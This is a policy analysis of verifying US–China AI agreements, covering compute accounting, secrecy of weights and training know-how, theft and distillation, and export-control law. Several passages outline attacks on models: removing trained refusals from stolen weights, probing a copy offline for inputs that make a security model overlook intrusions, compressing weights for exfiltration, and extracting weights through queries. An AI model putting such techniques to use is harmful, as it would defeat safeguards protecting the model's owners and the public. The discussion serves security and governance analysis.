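# Code access and secrecy in international AI verification

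## What an AI agreement would have to check

International AI verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether states keep agreements about artificial intelligence. Researchers in the field borrow heavily from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control, where governments have spent decades working out how to prove compliance without revealing everything they have. This is very hard with AI because the most direct proof of what a developer has done is in its code, trained models and data centre records, which governments and companies guard from their rivals.

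### One model, from training to use

In this hypothetical example, which uses round numbers, a company is building a language model. It first chooses an architecture, the design that sets how many layers of calculation the network has, how large they are and how they connect. This architecture has 500 billion adjustable numbers, called weights. At first they are random, so the model produces gibberish.

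Training gives the weights their values. The company feeds the model 10 trillion fragments of text, each a word or part of a word, and has it predict every next fragment from the ones before. After each batch the training software works out how each weight would have to shift to make the predictions slightly better, and shifts it. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six arithmetic operations per weight per fragment, so the total is

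6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

This amount of calculation is the model's training compute, though people also use "compute" for the chips that supply it. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips working in step need 7.5 million seconds, or a little under three months. A training run is a continuous use of many chips, like this one, to produce or improve a model's weights.

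Besides chips, text and a network design, the company needs engineers who know how fast to adjust the weights, how to filter and mix the text, what to do when learning stalls, and how to keep going when some of the 10,000 chips fail. The company's training methods consist of this know-how and the related code, settings and data choices. After the main training run, the company usually does further runs that change the weights again, for example by rewarding the model for correct answers or for refusing dangerous requests.

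Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who has it can run the model, given enough chips and the right software. Producing one answer takes far less compute than training the model. Each fragment of output takes roughly two operations per weight, so an answer of 1,000 fragments takes about 10¹⁵ operations, and 30 billion such answers use as much compute as the training run did. But a service that gives a billion answers a day uses that much in a month, often on the same kind of chips. An outsider who sees only a busy data centre therefore cannot easily tell whether its owner is training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

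### How sure is sure enough

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines the verifiability of an agreement as the extent to which the states in it can determine whether the others are complying. Verifiability is a matter of degree because the evidence is never complete, and someone has to decide how much doubt to accept.

Mark Daley, writing in the online defence and strategy magazine War on the Rocks in August 2026, gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban would have required on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures came from political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, not from technical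 experts, and both governments knew that inspections also create openings for espionage. The talks failed, partly over other disagreements. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checking.

Under a mutual agreement, each party inspects and is inspected. A government that demands seven inspections abroad has to be ready to accept seven at home, and its own security services may object.

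### Compute, training, capability and use

How much there is to inspect depends on what the agreement regulates, and "limits on AI" may mean any of four different things.

Compute is the easiest of them to count. States could cap the operations in a single run, or require one another to report runs above a certain size. A checker would then want to know how many chips the other side has, where they are, how they are connected and what they have been doing. Some of this can be learned without access from the other side, through satellite imagery, signals intelligence and other monitoring that arms controllers call national technical means. Each chip in the example, with its share of cooling and networking, draws more than a kilowatt, so the run needs more than ten megawatts for three months and a building large enough to house the equipment. An inventory of chips also lets the checker calculate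 the most a state can have computed, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they could have run. If the inspected state can credibly account for nearly all of that, too little remains for a large secret run. The method fails if the inventory is incomplete.

Checking rules on training methods requires deeper access to a developer's work. States might forbid developers to train on certain data about pathogens, or require them to stop and test a model at set points in a training run. The evidence of compliance is in the training code, the data, the logs and the copies of the weights saved during the run. Satellite images would show none of this. The files a verifier would read to confirm compliance are largely the ones a competitor would want in order to copy the method.

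A government that worries about what models can do may prefer to limit that directly, for instance by banning the release of any model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. To check compliance, an inspecting state would want results from tests on the real weights with the model's trained refusals disabled, preferably tests that its own people ran or watched. Even good tests can miss a capability, because a failed attempt shows only that these testers did not elicit it in the time they had. The inspecting state also needs some reason to believe that the model it tested is the one in service. Counting compute avoids both problems, but compute is only a proxy for capability. Daley points out that better algorithms change the relation between the two. A training run that complies with a compute threshold today could therefore produce a model that would have needed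 a much larger run when negotiators set the threshold.

Rules on use are the hardest to check. If states agreed that a human must approve every strike, the evidence would be in command procedures, operating logs and the software inside weapons, which armed forces do not show to adversaries. An army could also install different software the day after the inspectors left. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI-enabled devices in sensitive domains such as weapons, but they are much more hopeful about data centres. Even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, they judged that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment there within a few years if they tried seriously. Under one such scheme, states would first have to build and install special-purpose verification hardware, so the estimate is partly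 a forecast of how long unfinished engineering work will take.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up an AI dialogue during trade consultations on 20 to 23 September 2026 and held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two sides also agreed to create a communication channel for AI-related incidents, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed both steps at their Washington summit that week. In mid-November VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational. It was also unclear what would count as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wondered whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Such a hotline may well be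 useful in a crisis, but it sets no limits for a verifier to check.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule covers how AI is used. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention a military rule. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Udinmwen's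 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Reports from early December add nothing about the agreement. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* describes new friction over chips, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes military talks on preventing accidents; both expect another Trump–Xi meeting later that month. As of early December 2026, none of the reported outcomes includes verification, or any limit on AI development that would need it.

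### A reference agreement

There is no real agreement to examine, so the following sections use a hypothetical one from Daley's article. Under it, neither the United States nor China may carry out a training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips unless it declares the run in advance and allows monitoring of it. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the company in the example, at 3 × 10²⁵, would have to report its plans before starting.

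Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to generate records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two states, would receive narrowly specified records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would request managed access, meaning an inspection under agreed limits that let the host shield anything irrelevant to compliance. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

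Under the bargain, each side may train models as large as it likes, provided that the other knows. Daley considers this weaker than a cap on capability but still useful, because it reduces the harm surprise can do. It makes sense only if both governments expect to go on developing AI and neither thinks that a small lead will turn into a lasting monopoly. A state that expects its lead to become permanent would lose by giving warning, and Daley accepts that it would have no incentive to join. He assumes the common interest without trying to prove it. Others doubt that it exists. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as The Straits Times reported.

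Restricting the agreement to two countries is another simplification. Daley says a real regime would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. Chinese companies have already trained models on advanced American chips by renting capacity in Southeast Asian data centres. WPXI reports that Washington moved to restrict this practice in November.

A checker under this agreement must confirm that declared runs match their declarations and, harder still, gain confidence that there are no undeclared runs. A state might hide a whole cluster or spread a run across firms or countries. For example, four companies could each perform 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold of 10²⁵, and pass the weights from one to the next. Verifying a cap on training compute would require nearly the same evidence, since checkers would have to count the operations in known runs and have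 grounds for believing that there are no unknown ones. If states cannot verify the reference agreement, they probably cannot verify a compute cap either.

### The case that verification is impossible

To judge whether a run stayed below the threshold, Daley writes, a monitor might seek information on chip inventories, the connections between chips, their utilisation, network traffic and the training workload itself. The same information could tell a rival how quickly a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Political scientists have modelled this trade-off formally for arms control in general. Applied to AI, it suggests an argument with four premises:

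1. Limits on AI development need verification.
2. Verification needs access to code, weights or computing records.
3. Access gives away the secret.
4. No state will accept that.

Therefore states cannot verify limits on AI development.

The following sections test this argument, whose premises are not equally secure. States sometimes sign agreements that they have no standing means of verifying, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, though an unverified promise does little to reassure a nervous rival. The second premise is more plausible for rules on training methods than for rules on compute, where part of the evidence is visible from outside. As for the fourth, the governments of 1963 were negotiating over whether to allow three inspections or seven, which suggests that states weigh exposure against other interests and will sometimes accept a little of it.

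The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Daley thinks that monitoring has to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state must be able to separate the proof of compliance from everything else and check for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He calls it conjecture whether anyone can build that for AI computing against a determined state. Harack and colleagues are more confident, and their proposals include a data centre that both sides have verified and that runs privacy-preserving computations. How good the filter has to be depends on what a rival could do with a leaked copy of the weights, or with a look at the architecture or the training code.

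## What weights, architectures and training methods give away

A developer has several secrets that inspectors might see: the weights, the architecture, the training code, the training data and the records of what people use the model for. A rival could use each one differently, so the harm an inspection could do depends on which of them the inspectors can take away.

### What a copy of the weights is worth

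A thief who copies the example model's weights avoids the three-month training run on 10,000 chips. Much later work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand fragments of text. To run the model, the thief also needs chips and the architecture, but may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

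A stolen copy of a model is also beyond its owner's control. A company that serves a model from its own data centres can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this to a thief who runs the model elsewhere. The company also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove those refusals through further training, at a small fraction of the original training cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and then distribute the unrestricted model at scale. A theft by one state could therefore endanger both, since the thief may not guard the weights any better than the owner did.

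A rival might also leave its copy unchanged and study it. Suppose an army uses the example model to look for intruders in its networks. A rival that can reach the model only as a customer has to test it a little at a time while the company watches. A rival with the weights can try millions of inputs on its own chips without the company or the army knowing, observe the internal calculations that each input sets off, and collect the inputs that make the model overlook an attack. Because the two copies are identical, most of these inputs will also work against the army's model, unless other software around the model catches them.

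These uses lose their value at different speeds. The file's value as a product depends on its lead over whatever the thief could otherwise train, buy or download, and that lead shrinks with every new release. A known weakness stays useful for as long as the model is in service, which in military equipment could be years after better models come out.

### A terabyte and ten kilobytes

The example model's weights fill one terabyte, as would a trillion weights at one byte each. A written description of the architecture and training recipe might take ten kilobytes, or about 1,600 words. It would cover the number and width of the layers, the main settings, the mix of text and the order of the training stages. The weights are larger by a factor of

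10¹² ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁸,

or a hundred million. An engineer can learn the important parts of the description by heart and write them down at home. Nobody can memorise a terabyte, so the weights have to leave the building on a device or over a network, where guards and monitoring software have a chance of noticing.

The table gives rough sizes for the secrets in the example and how long each would take to send over a connection of one million bits a second. The sizes are based on four bytes per fragment of text and 40 bytes per line of code.

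| Secret | Rough size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Training text (10 trillion fragments) | 40 terabytes | 10 years |
| Weights | 1 terabyte | 3 months |
| A million government queries with answers (1,000 fragments each) | 4 gigabytes | 9 hours |
| Training code (50,000 lines) | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds |
| Description of architecture and recipe | 10 kilobytes | under 0.1 seconds |

A data centre can exploit this difference by limiting how fast data may leave. Under the limit in the table, a thief would need three months undetected to copy the weights but could take the recipe at once. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that compression designed for the purpose can significantly shorten the time a thief needs. If it shrank the file to a quarter of its size, three months would become 23 days. A limit also gives little protection at a site that serves the public.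 At a billion answers a day, the service in the example sends out about four terabytes of text daily, four times the size of the weights. A room where inspectors run a few tests sends out far less, so the limit there can be much tighter.

Weights are also easier to contain because few people need the file itself. Engineers use the weights constantly, but nearly always by running the model, which a company can allow through an interface that prevents copying. But the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run faster all have to know its architecture.

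### Know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work on weights to techniques and design know-how. A stolen weights file gives the thief one finished model, whereas a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. A rival that had learned this technique before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but it could have made each of its later models much more usable.

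Compute savings give a rough measure of what such techniques are worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving each year. A state that obtained a year of such progress early could do with 10,000 chips what would otherwise take about 28,000.

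The reference agreement requires states to declare training runs above 10²⁵ operations. At the historical rate of progress in training methods, a model that needs 3 × 10²⁵ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about thirteen months. A state that stole thirteen months' worth of methods could therefore train an equally good model without having to declare it. Inspectors who took training methods home would weaken the limit they had come to check. This calculation probably overstates the danger, since much of the progress behind the historical rate was published. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how large their unpublished advantage is.

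Know-how is also worth little without the chips, data and capable engineers needed to use it, although a thief who lacks them could sell it to someone better equipped. This offers Washington and Beijing little reassurance, because each has a rival with a large AI industry. A state that is short of chips may even gain more from better methods than from a finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models reportedly matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute and budget. They add that DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and that analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

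Some techniques give an advantage for a few weeks and others for years. A technique loses its value when something better replaces it or a competitor finds it independently. Competitors can also sometimes guess a technique from the product. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, was easy to recognise this way, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the product.

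Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to take. Some of the twenty experts at the workshop behind the RAND study said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying most current language models, could leak through an overheard telephone call. They worried most about employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties, former employees, and foreign intelligence officers who know how to steer a conversation. An inspector who talks to engineers for a week is in a good position to learn such ideas, and searching his bags when he leaves would not stop him from taking them with him.

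The details of one company's architecture are less valuable. A rival would learn the shape of the network from them but not how to train it, and outsiders can already work out some of them, perhaps from the model's outputs and the time it takes to answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites research in which an attacker can, over time, recover approximate weights or information about the architecture just by sending queries to a model. Training code is more useful than a description because it contains all the settings and saves a rival months of trial and error. Copying two megabytes of code takes seconds, but someone who is only allowed to read it on a screen will remember a few important settings at best.

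### Training data and records of use

Training data are the bulkiest item in the table and, for the most part, the least secret. Nevo and colleagues note that developers often scrape the text from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival can collect much of it too. The valuable parts are the material that others cannot get, such as problems written by paid experts, and the method of cleaning and mixing the rest. The method is know-how and would fit on a few pages. Good text keeps its value longer than most techniques because a developer can reuse it for the next model. If a government has trained a model on its classified files, the data contain secrets unrelated to AI, and the model may repeat parts of them.

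Records of how a government uses a model would help a rival understand that government more than they would help it build AI. They could show which foreign units the government's analysts ask about, which decisions it leaves to the model, and what it does not know. A question about tomorrow's operation may be worthless to a rival next week, but one that points to an informant can endanger that person for decades. Four gigabytes of queries would be easy to copy, and a single query may be enough to cause such harm. A company can recover from the theft of its weights by training a better model, but that would not undo what a rival has learned from a government's records.

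Checkers under the reference agreement would still have a reason to ask about these records, because a state that says a busy data centre is only answering queries has to support that claim. The checkers need to know how much computation the queries used, but they do not need to read the queries if someone can show that the total is reliable without revealing the text.

### How well developers protect them

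Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing it, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that each level should stop. The 2026 RAND team used the same levels for know-how and listed 44 ways of stealing it, six of which apply only to know-how.

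| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of one operation | Some of the measures added for know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Detection software on key devices |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research |
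| 4 | Leading cyber powers in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | The same powers in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No remote work, living quarters on site |

For weights, level 2 already keeps the file on servers and off laptops. Level 3 gives fewer people access and makes them work through interfaces that resist copying. Level 4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit output. Even level 5 is defined only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. The higher levels would also change how researchers work, and protecting know-how would change it more than protecting weights, because know-how is in conversations as well as on servers. Experts disagreed about how far to go. Those with a background in intelligence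 mostly thought measures such as shielded rooms were essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

There is little evidence on how secure AI developers are today. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to level 3, while others have made no public commitment. Some improvements, such as securing facilities and hardware supply chains, would probably take years. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, still lists protection against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in the field. At the end of November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued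 that the US government must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions.

A government that cannot keep determined spies out of its laboratories may lose less by admitting inspectors than it thinks, because a rival could already have what the inspectors would see. But weak security also makes agreements harder to check, because an agreement that requires states to monitor every running copy of a model fails if one copy of the weights is stolen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore lists protecting weights against theft among the preparations that have to begin early. It also proposes a data centre where checkers could repeat some of a state's declared computations and which all parties would trust not to leak them, though it calls this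 "a tall order".

### Theft, leaks and distillation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, though attackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways, including by infiltrating Microsoft's email systems. The lack of documented thefts is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts consulted by Nevo and colleagues said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such intruders also often stay undiscovered for years.

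According to RAND's 2024 study, developers have permanently lost control of a leading model through leaks at least once, and perhaps twice. The two incidents involved Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both models leaked without a break-in, after the companies sent copies to outsiders. Meta had given its weights to researchers who applied for them, and Mistral had given a model to early customers. The risk of sharing copies is a good reason for any inspection scheme to keep the weights where they are.

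A rival can also gain from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models, for example to make a small one imitate a large one. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale and against the owners' terms of use (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies extracted billions of fragments of text in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that this saved them significant time and money.

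If the accusation is right, very little text was enough, since ten billion fragments would be a thousandth of the text in the example training run. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' development, not a supplement to it. The number of requests is evidence that the companies wanted the outputs, but it doesn't establish how much of their models' ability came from them. GPT-5 is also among the American models that DeepSeek allegedly drew on for V3 and R1, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so it can have contributed only to later versions. The accusers work for one side in the rivalry, although American companies hold the logs that could confirm the accusations.

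Distillation gives the rival an imitation of the model without its original weights, so it is less useful for finding the original's hidden weaknesses. The Google DeepMind researchers think a model's refusals might limit the copying of dangerous abilities in particular. Still, any company that sells access to a model gives away some of what the model can do. An inspector who only queries a model already on sale learns little that a paying customer could not. The inspector learns much more if the model is unreleased or if the company has switched off its refusals for the test.

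### What open weights imply

Some developers publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in 2026, list DeepSeek-v4, Kimi-K2.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 as examples. They say that such models have consistently stayed a few months behind the best closed ones, but they do not say how they measured this. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot concedes its newer Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but claims it beats some leading closed models at certain tasks.

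Loke and Casper see published models as an opportunity for verification. Researchers anywhere can test one against an agreed standard, without special equipment and without trusting the state it comes from. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, without needing a treaty to get access. When a rule limits what a published model may be able to do, access to the weights reveals no secret, because the developer has already released them.

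Open weights are less helpful for other rules. Anyone with the file can count the weights, but training compute also depends on how much text the developer used. The file does not record that amount, so a checker cannot tell from the file whether the run crossed the threshold. A published model also does not show that its developer has no better one in reserve. Publication makes some rules harder to enforce, since nobody can monitor or recall the copies. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that "those safeguards are gone" when people run models on their own machines. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, nevertheless urged policymakers in July not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

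A lag of a few months also limits the commercial value of most closed weights. With open models so close behind, it is hard to see how a thief could wipe out years of technological advantage, as *AI Security Priorities* warns, unless the thief also learns the methods or takes a model that its developer has held back. But even a few months can matter a great deal. Loke and Casper themselves point to the serious cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's closed model Mythos, and a state that had such a model first could find and fix its own security flaws before others could exploit them.

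The lag may also depend on how much information leaks from the closed models. The American agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If open models keep up partly by learning from closed ones, protecting the closed models better would lengthen the lag and make the closed models' weights more valuable. Even an open model of equal ability would not show a rival the particular weaknesses of the closed model an army has deployed.

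Access to commercial weights is less likely to give away secrets than the companies' precautions suggest, particularly if the file never leaves the building. Access is much more likely to give away training methods, which an inspector can remember, and a government's own queries. Governments may judge the secrecy of weights differently from companies, because a state that has classified a model or restricted its export will treat the weights as secret regardless of what a rival can already download.

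## When an AI model becomes a state secret

Governments own their nuclear warheads and can show them to inspectors, but most AI weights and architectures belong to companies. An agreement between the United States and China would oblige the two governments to provide access to company property that national law may forbid the companies to disclose.

### Who owns the weights

The weights of a commercial model are normally a trade secret. American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors lack it and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it from them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how US courts might treat AI regulation, add that a developer may hold copyright in its code and datasets and perhaps patents on its architecture. The owner may show a trade secret to anyone, usually under a nondisclosure agreement. The government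 has no general right to pass the secret on.

Under export controls, a company still owns its model's weights but needs a licence before sharing them with a foreigner.

It is harder to say who controls a model adapted for classified work. Suppose the army that uses the example model to look for intruders pays the company to train it further on secret intelligence reports. The company owns the original weights, but the new weights may reproduce parts of the reports, so the government will decide who can see the new weights, whatever the contract says about ownership. The terms of such contracts are in dispute. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes proposed terms that would give the US government unrestricted use of the AI tools it buys. It also describes a court fight over the government's decision to label the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic tried to limit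 how its technology could be used.

A model resembles a warhead only if a government has built it or bought it outright, because one party then owns the secret, classifies it and can choose to reveal it.

| Kind of model | Who owns the weights | Who can let a foreign inspector see them |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Company | Company |
| Export-controlled | Company | Company, with a government licence |
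| Adapted for classified work | Depends on the contract | Government, and perhaps the company as well |
| Built or bought by the state | Government | Government |

### From controlling weights to controlling access

The US first controlled the export of model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on the spread of advanced chips, usually called the diffusion rule. Its Federal Register abstract lists a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (dual-use models have both civilian and military applications). The threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, so the developer of the example model, at 3 × 10²⁵, could have exported it without a licence.

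BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but they never had to. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau later told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May, and said it would formally rescind the rule and write a replacement. A year later, Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, still described the weights control as one that BIS does not enforce. The control seems to have lapsed in practice, whether or not BIS has formally rescinded it.

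On 12 June 2026 the department went much further and directed Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Mythos has unusually strong hacking abilities, and Fable is essentially the same model with safeguards for public use. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had turned up only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It still switched both models off for everyone, because it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had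 sent the directive.

The Commerce Department cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), considers both uses novel. The diffusion rule had covered model weights, a file that somebody could carry abroad. The June letter covered the model itself and treated a foreigner's access to it over the internet as an export, even though the weights stayed where they were. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill to give BIS the missing power to control remote access was still before Congress. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

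This reading of the law affects inspectors more than the old control did, because it applies even to a test in which the weights never leave the building. Reddie explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" even when both parties are in the United States. A Chinese inspector typing test questions into a terminal in California would therefore have been receiving an export, and a company that allowed this without a licence would have risked breaking the law.

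On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order's licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on protocols and releases for future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The whole episode took eighteen days, and an ordinary federal regulation would have taken far longer. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for the White House's first review, 30 to 60 for public comment and up to 90 for a final review, or up to eight months in total, excluding drafting.

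### Licensing without a licence law

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which seemed to promise a lighter approach. It directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) nevertheless criticised it for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

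On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies and agencies got the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the same report, a White House official denied that the administration approves private releases.

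Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The inference is reasonable, although the Center is an advocacy group and the article is openly hostile to the president. A company asked to delay a launch two weeks after a competitor lost its best products overnight would think hard before refusing. But no developer is known to have refused, so it is unclear what the penalty would be.

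CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* and asked, among other things, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such sharing already happens between allies. Anthropic says that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Under the wording of the June letter, British testers would have needed a licence to continue.

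Two provisions of the executive order could also hinder an inspection agreement. The first makes government access to a model subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements, so officials may know a great deal about a model but have no right to tell the other state. The second sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers partly on that basis. Scores from the classified tests are government information even if the model is on sale to the public.

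### Chinese secrets law and the move towards closed models

MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that Beijing is moving towards a similar system, in which only approved users could access the most capable Chinese models, which would stay closed. That would reverse the usual Chinese practice of publishing weights. He attributes the change to fear that the United States would use such models to attack Chinese networks, which parallels the American worry about Mythos. China already reviews the content AI systems produce before companies release them, and he thinks it could easily extend that review to security. His article is an opinion piece that names no regulation, so it is evidence of where Chinese policy is heading but does not show that a rule is in force.

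China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, defines state secrets as matters of national security and interest that, by legal procedure, only a limited group may know for a limited time. Science and technology is one of the fields it lists. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers commercial secrets, which are technical, business and other commercial information that is not public, that has commercial value and that its holder has taken precautions to protect. An unreleased AI model would presumably start as a commercial secret. It could become a state secret if an authorised body decided that a leak would harm national security, and outsiders might never hear of the decision.

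China also restricts exports of privately owned technology. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled technologies, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to open its training code to American inspectors might need permission under export law as well as secrecy law.

### Restricted Data

The United States has a much stricter form of secrecy for nuclear weapons. Scientists began it before any law required it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back several results, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher retell the story from an official history of classification, whose author thought that publishing the American result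 might have changed the German programme significantly.

Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called Restricted Data. The category now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category.

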